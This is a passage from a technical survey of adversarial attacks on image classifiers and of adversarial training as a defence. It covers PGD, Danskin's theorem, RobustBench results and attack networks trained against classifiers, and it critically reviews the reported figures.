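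In the AGN study, 301 people each judged whether 30 frames looked real, half of them real designs. They called 61% of the real patterns real, compared with 47% of the AGN patterns. Among digital attacks, they called 49% of the AGN patterns real, compared with 31% from the earlier attack. For frames made for many wearers, the figure was only 38%. The discriminator therefore measurably improved realism here, which the AdvGAN experiments did not show. Participants saw only flat pictures of patterns that all had the same shape, with nobody wearing them, so the study compares designs well but doesn't show whether an airport guard would notice the glasses on someone's face.

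The method can also generate whole images. Sharif and colleagues retrained ten digit generators against an MNIST classifier and generated 600,000 samples, of which the classifier mislabelled 8.34%. An automatic filter then kept the 5,004 most likely to be readable, a tenth of the mislabelled samples. That yield is far below AT-GAN's, but an attacker may not mind because a generator can produce samples with little compute.

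### Latent spaces of newer models

Newer generative models give an attacker a latent space that covers photographs of almost anything. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses the variational autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model. The autoencoder's encoder compresses an image into a smaller array of numbers, and its decoder turns the array back into an image. The attack, LTA, encodes a photograph, adjusts the compressed version for 150 steps to raise a substitute classifier's loss, and decodes the result. Each step averages over random resizing and cropping so that the attack still works after the target's own preprocessing.

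Song and colleagues searched a latent space to escape the pixel budget. LTA starts from an existing photograph and keeps a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, but enforces it only through a penalty, so the search may exceed it. LTA aims to produce attacks that transfer between networks. Its decoder tends to turn small latent changes into broad, smooth changes to the image. Shaar and colleagues argue that different architectures share a sensitivity to these changes, whereas fine pixel noise exploits quirks of a single network.

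On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, examples that LTA made on a ResNet-50 classifier fooled nine networks (including ResNet-50 itself) 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 83.4% for the best competing attack. The gain was largest on vision transformers, which process images very differently from ResNet-50. On one of them, the success rate rose from 49.5% to 71.3%. LTA also did better against a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean the image before classification, with a success rate of 63.9% compared with 35.5%.

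Some of this lead may come from larger changes to the images. Shaar and colleagues report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how close two images are, of 22.3 decibels for LTA. An attack that kept every pixel within 16 of its original value would score at least 24.0. LTA's figure corresponds to a typical change of almost 20 per pixel, so the penalty did not keep the images within the stated budget. Passing a photograph through the autoencoder already changes it by about 13 per pixel.

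People can also see the changes. Eight participants judged single images as original or modified, and they called 91.5% of clean photographs original but only 19.0% of LTA's images. The figure was 57.0% for DiffAttack, an older attack based on a diffusion model, although DiffAttack fooled the nine networks only 51.1% of the time. Shaar and colleagues treat the study as only indicative because it was so small, but the gap between 91.5% and 19.0% is too large to be explained by the small number of participants. A powerful image generator evidently does not by itself make an attack hard to see.

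## Adversarial training: a classifier trained against gradient attacks

In the attacks described so far, the target classifier stayed fixed while the attacker optimised against it. In adversarial training, the classifier learns from the attacks as well. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already trained on FGSM examples in 2014. Three years later, Mądry and colleagues wrote the method as a minimax problem, and most later work starts from their formula:

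$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change $\delta$ that moves no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The inner maximisation is an ordinary attack on a fixed classifier, and the outer minimisation trains the classifier. Mądry and colleagues trace this kind of worst-case optimisation back to Abraham Wald's work on statistics in the 1930s and 1940s.

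If the loss on an image stays close to zero for every allowed change, no attack within the budget can fool the classifier on that image. Confirming this requires the true maximum of the loss over those changes, but PGD gives only a lower bound on it. Robust accuracy measured with PGD, or any other particular attack, is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

The formula is a min-max problem like the GAN objective, but the players differ. In a GAN, the generator minimises on the outside and the discriminator maximises on the inside, keeping its weights from one step to the next. In adversarial training, the classifier minimises on the outside, and the inner maximisation is over pixel changes, which the attacker computes afresh for each input and discards after one update. The maximum is inside the average, so each input gets its own worst-case change. An attack network that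 produced the changes for all inputs could at best match this.

The order of play also differs in practice. In the original GAN, the discriminator took one gradient step before each generator step. Mądry and colleagues gave the attacker 7 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST before each classifier step, which brought the attack much closer to the best response to the current classifier. The classifier's weights are fixed before the attacker moves, and the classifier uses a single set of weights rather than one drawn at random from several.

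### One training step

1. Draw a small batch of labelled images.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget and run PGD from there, with the classifier's weights fixed.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their original labels, and move the weights a little way down its gradient. This gradient treats the attacked images as constants.

With a budget of 0.25, FGSM changed the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.25, 0.45, −0.15), which the three-input classifier with weights (2, −1, 1) misclassified. Adversarial training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at this attacked input, which is (−0.13, −0.24, 0.08). A step of size 1 against the gradient changes the weights to (2.13, −0.76, 0.92).

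The step raises the clean score from 0.90 to 1.00. It also lowers the sum of the absolute weights from 4 to 3.82, and this sum determines how far an attack can push the score down. The score under attack rises from −0.1 to 0.05, so the classifier gets the attacked input right. An ordinary training step of the same size on the clean input would raise the clean score to 0.99, but it would also raise the sum to 4.12 and leave the score under attack negative.

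### Danskin's theorem and its limits

Treating the attacked images as constants looks like a mistake, because the worst change depends on the weights and moves when they do. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, gives conditions under which this makes no difference. Let $g(\theta, \delta)$ be the loss on one input and $\phi(\theta) = \max_\delta g(\theta, \delta)$ the loss under the worst change. If $g$ has a continuous gradient in $\theta$, the set of allowed changes is closed and bounded, and a single change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

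$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

This holds because a small shift of $\delta^*$ has no first-order effect on the loss. Either the loss is flat in $\delta$ at the maximum, or the budget rules out any shift that would raise it.

We can check this in a game with loss $(u - v)^2$, where the defender picks $u$ and the attacker picks $v$ between 0 and 1. At $u = 0.6$, the attacker's best reply is $v = 0$. With $v$ held at 0, the gradient with respect to $u$ is $2u = 1.2$. The worst-case loss near $u = 0.6$ is $u^2$, so its slope there is also 1.2.

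Deep networks break the theorem's conditions. Their loss has kinks because common activation functions do, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Mądry and colleagues expect training almost never to land exactly on a kink. PGD may also stop at a local maximum. They argue that this point is still the true maximum over some smaller set of changes, so the step makes progress against that weaker attacker. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) says that the theorem does not strictly apply but the method works in practice.

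*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that a bad enough attack can stop training altogether. In the toy game, suppose the defender plays $u = 0.2$ and the attacker starts its search at $v = 0.2$. Both players' gradients are zero there, so neither player moves, even though the worst reply, $v = 1$, would have caused a loss of 0.64. Random starting points make this unlikely.

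When several attacks are equally bad, a step against the gradient for one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Their result contradicts Mądry and colleagues, who state, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that any nonzero gradient at a worst-case change gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. The toy game contains a counterexample. At $u = ½$, the replies 0 and 1 are equally bad. The gradient for $v = 0$ is 1, so the defender moves down, say to 0.4. The attacker then switches to $v = 1$, and the loss rises from 0.25 to 0.36. In their proof, Mądry and colleagues check only that the loss rises along the gradient and conclude that it must fall in the opposite direction, but at a kink it can rise in both directions.

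In the toy game, ½ is the defender's best choice, so no direction would have helped. With more weights, a step can raise the highest loss even when another step would lower it. Suppose two changes to the input tie for the highest loss, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). A step of 0.1 against the first gradient lowers the first loss by 0.1 but raises the second by 0.2. Mixing 70% of the first gradient with 30% of the second gives (0.1, 0.3), and a step against this mixture lowers both losses equally. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction, looks for the best such mixture across a finite set of adversarial examples.

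Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties can have the same effect when steps are not tiny, and measurements by Mądry and colleagues suggest that near-ties are common. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The attacks ended at many different maxima, in directions almost at right angles, with very similar losses. The researchers took this as good news because it suggests that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. It also means that many different changes to an image raise the loss almost as much as the worst one does.

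In practice, the flaw seems to matter less than one might expect. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training with the corrected direction. But Latorre and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary PGD training still gives better results for networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, a very common combination, and that current theory cannot explain why.

Optimising each player fully in turn would not restore a guarantee either. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that alternating best responses may never converge, even for a linear classifier in a game with a unique and robust pure equilibrium. The third input of the small classifier shows how this can happen. Its value is 0.1 and its weight is positive, so the attacker moves it to −0.15. A defender who trains to completion on that data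 makes the weight negative. The attacker then moves the input to 0.35, and the weight turns positive again. The cycle ends only if the attacker moves the input to exactly zero and the defender ignores it, but the defender then loses an input that was informative when there was no attack.

### The results of 2017

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. It classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under their strongest attack, 100 steps of PGD from 20 random starts. An ordinary network of the same design scored 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under one-step FGSM.

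For CIFAR-10, the budget was 8 on the 0–255 scale. The table shows the percentage accuracy of one wide network after three kinds of training.

| Training data | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| FGSM examples | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD examples | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

On CIFAR-10, PGD training raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to nearly half, but lowered accuracy on clean images by eight points. Against examples transferred from a separately trained copy, the network was 64.2% accurate. Mądry and colleagues called this performance "still far from satisfactory".

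Robust classification also needed larger networks. The smallest MNIST networks could learn from ordinary digits, but when trained against PGD they gave every digit the same label. On CIFAR-10, a narrower version of the network reached 79.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.7% under attack.

MNIST was the easier case partly because its pixels are mostly black or white. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST network used only three of its 32 filters, each of which set dark pixels to zero. Such a threshold erases small changes to a black background. It would also erase much of a photograph, which is probably one reason the success on MNIST did not carry over. Thresholding was not enough by itself, since networks with thresholds built in by hand but no adversarial training failed on every test image under attack.

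### Overfitting to the attack

Each PGD step needs another forward and backward pass through the network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that with a ten-step attack, each training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Training on FGSM examples takes much less, but it can leave the network vulnerable to PGD. The network in the middle row of the table scores higher on FGSM images than on clean ones and gets nothing right under PGD.

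FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, so the change carries information about the label. The attack also produces just one change per image, and a network can learn to resist only that one. Its robustness to stronger attacks can then collapse within a single training run, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 42.7% at the best point in training and 1.6% at the end. At small perturbation budgets the loss is closer to linear, so FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD, and one-step training is much safer.

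PGD training has a milder problem, which Rice and colleagues named robust overfitting in 2020. Accuracy on attacked test images peaks soon after the first reduction in the learning rate and then declines, whereas in ordinary training test accuracy usually doesn't fall when a network trains for longer. In Robey and colleagues' experiments, a PGD-trained network's accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack fell from 45.9% at its best point to 39.5% at the end of training, while its clean accuracy hardly changed. The simplest remedy is to stop early, using a separate set of images to find the peak.

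Adversarial training also gives little protection against attacks it did not include. After the single step above, the small linear classifier resists changes of up to 0.263 per input, barely more than the 0.25 it was trained for. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network drops sharply just beyond 0.3. Other kinds of perturbation, such as those limited in total length instead of per pixel, require their own training. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites a benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Under the worst of these attacks, the models did worse than random guessing.

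### Robust accuracy in 2026

The main record of progress is RobustBench, a public leaderboard. It tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and the query-based Square Attack. A classifier gets credit for an image only if all four fail. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier scores 44.04%, close to the 45.8% they reported in 2017. Many other defences did far worse than their inventors had claimed, and a few scored below 2%.

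In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 classifier on the list was Bartoldson and colleagues' from 2024, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy at a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The list had no entries from after 2024, so newer work may be missing. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the classifier first in June. Another entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' finished network and reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to that operation lowers the figure to 73.10%, below the original network's score.

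The table shows the main line of progress on CIFAR-10, with figures in per cent. All the networks except the small PreActResNet-18 are WideResNets, whose names give their depth and width.

| Year | Network | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 34-10 | none | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2020 | 70-16 | none | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 2021 | PreActResNet-18 | 100 million | 87.35 | 58.50 |
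| 2021 | 28-10 | 100 million | 87.50 | 63.38 |
| 2021 | 70-16 | 100 million | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | 70-16 | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024 | 94-16 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 |

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* trained all three of the 2021 networks on the same number of synthetic images, so comparing them gives a fair idea of how much size contributes. The largest scored almost eight points higher than the smallest. Synthetic images contributed about as much. The 70-16 network of 2021 scored nine points higher than the 70-16 network of 2020, which was trained without them, although other details of the training may also have changed. The smallest 2021 network also scored higher than the 70-16 network of 2020.

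CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images, and a network in adversarial training soon starts to overfit them. A generative model can supply many more. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reported further gains from improving the model that generates these images. Bartoldson and colleagues also used diffusion models and related generators. The generator with the best FID, 1.65, used a discriminator, an idea from GANs, to correct a diffusion model's samples. A network trained without any real CIFAR-10 images still reached 71.7%.

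To separate the effects of size, amount of data and image quality, Bartoldson and colleagues trained over 200 combinations of network and dataset and fitted a formula to the loss:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $A$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. $B'$ and $E'$ depend on the FID of the synthetic images. $E'$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. The fit showed that the 2023 record holder was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of its size, trained on more images, scored 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the record holder.

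The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. The record took somewhat more than $10^{21}$ operations. An extrapolation over almost nine orders of magnitude is not reliable in detail, but it strongly suggests that scaling up current methods will not be enough.

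### Images that people also misread

Part of the remaining gap comes from invalid test images. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. The three members' answers put human accuracy on the whole test set at 90.5%, assuming that people would also get right every image the network did. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had left no clear object or had turned the object into something else. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and human accuracy to 96.5%.

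With a perturbation budget of 8 on images of 32 × 32 pixels, an attack on a robust network can therefore change what people see. The budget was supposed to guarantee that the original label stays correct, but this evidence suggests that it sometimes does not. However, the study was small, and its participants knew its purpose. They also misread more than one in ten of the same pictures before the attack, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The comparison also favors people, because the attack was designed to fool the network.

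### The cost in clean accuracy

The best CIFAR-10 classifier still loses 20 percentage points of accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the top-ranked classifier on RobustBench has 75.22% accuracy on clean images and 42.66% under attack with the same perturbation budget.

Robust classifiers are also less accurate when nobody attacks them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. Where Bunzel found a published figure for an ordinary classifier with exactly the same architecture, the robust model was on average 7.9 points less accurate on clean images for CIFAR-10, 14.0 for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 for ImageNet, where the budget was 4 instead of 8.

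It is harder to say how much clean accuracy the most robust models lose. The top ten on CIFAR-10 average 93.65% on clean images, almost six points below the best ordinary classifier at 99.5%, but that classifier has a different design. RobustBench also lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 at 94.78%, only about one point above Bartoldson and colleagues' network, but the ordinary network is much smaller. A fair comparison would train the same large network on the same synthetic images without attacking it.

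### Is it a zero-sum game?

A classifier's owner wants few errors, but the number of errors has no useful gradient because it jumps at the decision boundary and is flat everywhere else. The attacker and defender therefore both use cross-entropy instead. Robey and colleagues argue that this works for the defender but not for the attacker. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is never smaller than the error, so a defender who makes it small also makes errors rare, but an attacker can increase it without causing an error.

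They illustrate this with two possible outcomes of an attack. Suppose there are ten classes, and one change leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.11, one other class with 0.09 and the remaining eight with 0.10 each. The cross-entropy loss is 2.21, but the classifier's answer is still right. Another change gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, which makes the answer wrong with a loss of only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy prefers the first change and misses the error. This conflict needs at least three classes, because with two the loss is highest exactly where the correct class has its lowest score.

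Robey and colleagues would have the attacker maximise the margin instead, meaning the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \max_{j \neq y} \; \big[f_\theta(x+\delta)_j - f_\theta(x+\delta)_y\big]$$

If the maximum of the attacker's objective is positive, the attack has found an error; otherwise no error exists within the budget. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the attacked image, so the two players now have different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum. The same happens in a GAN when the generator uses the substitute loss proposed in 2014.

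The argument about the objectives is correct, but the guarantee holds only if the attacker finds the true maximum. For a deep network, the margin is no easier to maximise than cross-entropy. BETA, the attack by Robey and colleagues, runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the best result, so it needs nine searches on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

BETA's robust-accuracy estimates for nine leading CIFAR-10 classifiers were within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's, with fewer steps per search. This supports attacking each wrong class separately, but the targeted version of PGD inside AutoAttack already did that. When run on its own for the same number of steps, it found at least as many errors as BETA on all nine classifiers.

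Mądry and colleagues had also tried a margin loss in 2017. Their CIFAR-10 network was 46.8% accurate under that attack and 45.8% accurate under PGD on cross-entropy, so changing the objective alone did not strengthen the attack. Against Robey and colleagues' own PGD-trained network, BETA found more errors than 40-step PGD, but only by 2.3 points. Cross-entropy attacks therefore overestimate robustness, but not by much for classifiers of this kind.

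Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with PGD and with BETA, and tested each at its best point in training and at the end. APGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training attack | Clean, best | PGD, best | PGD, end | APGD, best | APGD, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 45.91 | 39.45 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
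| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 | 45.22 | 45.00 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 | 49.20 | 48.70 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

BETA training shows almost no robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues conclude that the wrong objective causes robust overfitting, but the experiment can't establish this, because BETA also gives the attacker several times as much computation and more varied attacks. The size of the effect is uncertain too. APGD should be a stronger attack than plain PGD, yet it finds fewer errors at the end of PGD training, and the decline is less than two points when measured with APGD but more than six with PGD. With early stopping, the ten-step versions of the two methods are equally robust, and BETA's clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher.

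*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the argument and describes BETA training as "competitive" on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues set their record by training against a ten-step PGD attack, with a cross-entropy-based loss that also penalises changes in the prediction under attack. Their gains came from more and better images and a better balance between data and network size.

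## An attack network and a classifier trained against each other

PGD computes each image's perturbation from scratch and discards it after one update of the classifier. The attacker could instead be a network that keeps its weights from one update to the next, as a GAN's discriminator does. Hamm and Mehra (2017) studied such a contest in *Machine vs Machine*, using a single loss $f(u, v)$ that depends on the classifier's weights $u$ and the attack network's weights $v$. The classifier is trained to lower this loss and the attack network is trained to raise it, without a discriminator.

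### Eighty rounds of attack and retraining

Hamm and Mehra began with a simpler attacker, FGSM, to show what goes wrong when a defender only responds to the latest attack. They trained a convolutional network on clean MNIST digits and attacked it. They retrained it on an equal mixture of clean and attacked digits, attacked the retrained network, and repeated this for 80 rounds. The table gives error rates in per cent at an attack budget of $\eta = 0.2$. Their pixels run from −1 to 1, so this is equivalent to 0.1 on the 0–1 scale. Attack 1 is the set of examples made against the original network, attack 2 is the set made against the network from round 1, and so on.

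| Classifier | Clean digits | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 80 | New FGSM attack on this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.6 | 93.3 | 21.5 | 8.9 | 93.3 |
| After round 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 81.6 | 6.7 | 81.6 |
| After round 2 | 0.8 | 90.4 | 1.0 | 8.2 | 84.0 |
| After round 80 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 13.1 |

The first retraining cuts the network's error on attack 1 from 93.3% to 1.1%, but attack 2, made for the retrained network, raises the error to 81.6%. The second retraining protects against attack 2 but loses almost all the protection against attack 1, because each round uses only the latest examples. Attack 2 is just as specialised, fooling the original network only 21.5% of the time. Hamm and Mehra conclude that an error rate describes a pair of attack and defence, and that neither has a strength independent of the other.

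After 80 rounds, the classifier resists most of these attacks fairly well, at least at this budget. At $\eta = 0.4$, a new FGSM attack on the final classifier causes 3.1% errors, but the old examples from attack 1 cause 68.8%. Those examples stay within the same budget, so the classifier's worst-case error is at least 68.8%. The new attack's error rate is low because FGSM can no longer find the errors. The FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network that scored 0% under PGD had the same weakness.

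### The attack network

The attack network takes a clean image and its correct label and outputs an altered image $z_v(x, y)$ in one forward pass. It has three fully connected layers of 300 units, and no pixel may move by more than $\eta$. The two players share the loss

$$f(u, v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(u,\, z_v(x_i, y_i),\, y_i\big)$$

and the defender's problem is $\min_u \max_v f(u, v)$. Unlike in PGD training, the maximum is outside the average, because one set of weights has to serve all the images. That makes the attacker's options fewer but easier to learn, and what the network learns carries over to new images.

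Giving the attack network the correct label is a mild assumption, because FGSM also uses the label and an attacker usually knows what their own picture shows. Hamm and Mehra say that the network could work without the label but is easier to train with it.

The attack network is effective against a fixed classifier. At $\eta = 0.2$, it made the classifier from round 80 misclassify every test digit, while FGSM made it misclassify 13.1% of them.

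### Anticipating the attacker's next step

Hamm and Mehra look mainly for the minimax solution, in which the classifier commits first. They consider this the realistic order because an attacker can study a classifier once it is in use. For comparison, they also look for the maximin solution, in which the attack network commits first, and try the alternating gradient steps used for GANs, in which neither player accounts for the other's response.

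They point out that protecting privacy is the same problem with the roles swapped. The defender alters the data, such as records of someone's online activity, and the attacker is a classifier that tries to identify the person.

To find the minimax solution exactly, the defender would have to train the attack network to its optimum before every update. Hamm and Mehra instead let the defender anticipate a single gradient step. If the attacker's step size is $\sigma$, its next weights will be

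$$v^+ = v + \sigma\,\nabla_v f(u, v)$$

These depend on $u$, because the attacker's gradient does. When the defender differentiates the loss with respect to $u$, the chain rule therefore adds a second term:

$$\frac{df}{du} = \nabla_u f + \sigma\,\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial u\,\partial v}\,\nabla_v f$$

The second term is the gradient of $\frac{\sigma}{2}\lVert \nabla_v f \rVert^2$ with respect to $u$. The defender can therefore run ordinary gradient descent on a loss with a penalty:

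$$f(u, v) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert \nabla_v f(u, v) \rVert^2, \qquad \gamma = \sigma$$

A large gradient $\nabla_v f$ means that the attacker can raise the loss quickly by adjusting its weights, so the penalty moves the classifier towards weights where the attacker can raise the loss only a little. For gradient attacks, the same derivation yields a penalty on the loss's gradient with respect to the attacked image. The idea resembles the unrolled GAN, which trains the generator against the discriminator as it would be after several more updates.

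The size of $\gamma$ matters more than the derivation suggests. In the game with loss $uv$, where simultaneous gradient steps spiral outwards, the penalty is $\frac{\gamma}{2}u^2$. For steps of 0.1, the derivation gives $\gamma = 0.1$, which cancels the outward drift exactly but leaves the players circling the equilibrium without approaching it. With $\gamma = 1$, they spiral inwards, as they did under Huang and colleagues' penalty. Hamm and Mehra used $\gamma = 1$ in their experiments, with a reported learning rate of 0.001 for the attack network. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the training algorithm rescales the gradients, but the penalty probably worked more as a general stabiliser than as a forecast of the attacker's next step.

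Looking one small step ahead also doesn't prepare the defender for an attacker who changes tactics completely. In the game with loss $(u - v)^2$, with both numbers between 0 and 1, the penalty is $2\gamma(u-v)^2$. Like the loss, it pulls the defender towards the attacker's current number. If the players start at $u = 0.6$ and $v = 0.4$ and take steps of 0.1 with $\gamma = 1$, both settle at 0.3, where both gradients are zero. If the attacker then jumps to 1, the loss is 0.49, while a defender at 0.5 would have lost at most 0.25. Hamm and Mehra acknowledge that they can find only local solutions for deep networks.

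On MNIST, the three procedures settled at different error rates during training, highest for minimax and lowest for maximin. This order is expected, since the maximin value can never exceed the minimax value. But the procedures found only local solutions, so the gap does not show that the true minimax and maximin values differ.

### Attacks the classifier did not train on

Hamm and Mehra compared the defences by training a new attack network against each finished classifier. The table gives error rates in per cent on MNIST at $\eta = 0.3$ (0.15 on the 0–1 scale).

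| Classifier's training | FGSM | New attack network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits only | 98.3 | 100 |
| FGSM, 80 rounds | 35.2 | 88.7 |
| FGSM with penalty | 14.4 | 100 |
| Attack network, alternating steps | 15.8 | 3.2 |
| Attack network with penalty | 11.6 | 1.8 |

The classifier hardened against FGSM gets every digit wrong under the attack network. But the classifier trained against attack networks with the penalty gets only 11.6% wrong under FGSM, which it was not trained on. Hamm and Mehra infer that the two kinds of attack are different and that network attacks partly include gradient attacks.

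For the two FGSM-trained classifiers, the FGSM column repeats the worst result from the earlier tests with several sets of FGSM examples. FGSM examples made specifically against these two classifiers caused error rates of only 4.3% and 3.6%. There are no such figures for the classifiers that trained against attack networks, so the FGSM results may not be comparable.

A more serious problem is that the only gradient attack in these tests takes a single step. Hamm and Mehra show pictures of digits altered by the repeated form of FGSM but give no error rates for it. The attack network had 30,000 training steps to find the classifier's weaknesses, so it may have succeeded only because it searched more thoroughly. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network still classified 89.3% of digits correctly against 100 steps of PGD at twice this budget. The total failure of the FGSM-hardened classifier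 is therefore better evidence about one-step training than about gradient attacks in general. The 1.8% is no guarantee either, because nobody ran PGD on the classifier that achieved it.

On CIFAR-10, training against attack networks with the penalty protected the classifier from new attack networks but barely from FGSM. Hamm and Mehra rescaled each photograph by the spread of its own pixel values, so the same budget $\eta$ allows different pixel changes in different photographs. At the largest budget, $\eta = 0.08$, this classifier had an error rate of 26.6% under a new attack network, not far above the 22.2% of an ordinary classifier on clean images. Under FGSM its error rate was 77.5%, against 82.3% for the ordinary classifier. The classifier trained against FGSM with the penalty did better in the worst case, with error rates of 46.2% under FGSM and 60.7% under the attack network.

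The penalty itself helped only in some settings. With attack networks, it had no clear effect on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, it made little difference at the two smaller budgets, but at $\eta = 0.4$ it cut the error under a new attack network from 89.7% to 36.4%. With FGSM on MNIST, it lowered the worst error at three of the four budgets and raised it slightly at the other. Hamm and Mehra say that the penalised FGSM defence also outperforms the others on CIFAR-10, but at the two larger budgets it made more errors than the classifier from 40 rounds of simple retraining on every set of FGSM examples. It made fewer errors than that classifier against attack networks.

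Since a classifier can fail against attacks outside its training, Hamm and Mehra propose training it against whichever of several attacks currently does the most damage. These could include FGSM, its repeated form and attack networks of different designs. They left this for later because it takes so much computation. *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization*, a survey from 2020, describes a similar method, in which the defender faces a finite set of weak attackers. It notes that the largest of several losses equals their largest weighted average. That average is linear in the weights, so the inner problem of choosing the weights is concave and easy to solve. The defender's problem remains as hard as before, and the classifier is still protected only against the attacks included in its training.

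### Other generators in the training loop

Lee, Han and Lee (2017) had already trained a classifier against a generator in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*. They alternated between updating the classifier and updating the generator, which receives the loss gradient for each image and turns it into a perturbation. The classifier learns from both the original and the perturbed images. They were also interested in ordinary accuracy, and they report that the method significantly lowered the gap between training and test performance on the CIFAR datasets.

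Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, object that this method has no single minimax objective, because the two networks optimise related but different losses. Feeding the gradient to the generator also makes the update harder to compute, because the gradient depends on the classifier's weights. Their generator takes only the image as input. The classifier minimises the sum of its losses on clean and altered images, and the generator maximises the same sum. The classifier's objective also includes the same kind of gradient penalty as in *Machine vs Machine*, with a coefficient of 0.01.

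In early runs, the classifier tended to overpower the generator. Training reached points where the generator seemed unable to improve, although more gradient steps would have made it stronger. Wang and Yu therefore gave the generator five steps on each batch, or 25 on MNIST, before every classifier step. The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of their classifier and one they trained on PGD examples. The budget is 0.3 on the 0–1 scale for MNIST and about 8 on the 0–255 scale for CIFAR-10.

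| Data | Attacker in training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 98.70 | 95.46 | 92.92 |
| MNIST | Generator | 99.32 | 94.66 | 87.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 75.30 | 47.63 | 41.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | Generator | 91.08 | 72.81 | 44.28 |

On CIFAR-10, the generator-trained network appears to beat the PGD-trained one in every test, with accuracy 16 points higher on clean images and three points higher under PGD. But Wang and Yu write that the PGD-trained network was more accurate under PGD, which contradicts their table. The lead under PGD is also doubtful because ten steps may be too few for the attack to reach full strength against the generator-trained network. Increasing the steps from one to ten lowers that network's accuracy by 29 points, compared with six for the PGD-trained network, and there are no results for longer attacks.

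Wang and Yu recommend their method mainly against black-box attacks, which they tested with adversarial examples made against other networks. On CIFAR-10, their classifier had the highest accuracy in most of these tests, partly because it was more accurate on clean images. The exception was PGD examples made against a second network trained by the same method, which reduced its accuracy to 66.7%. An attacker who knows how the defender trained the classifier can train such a network.

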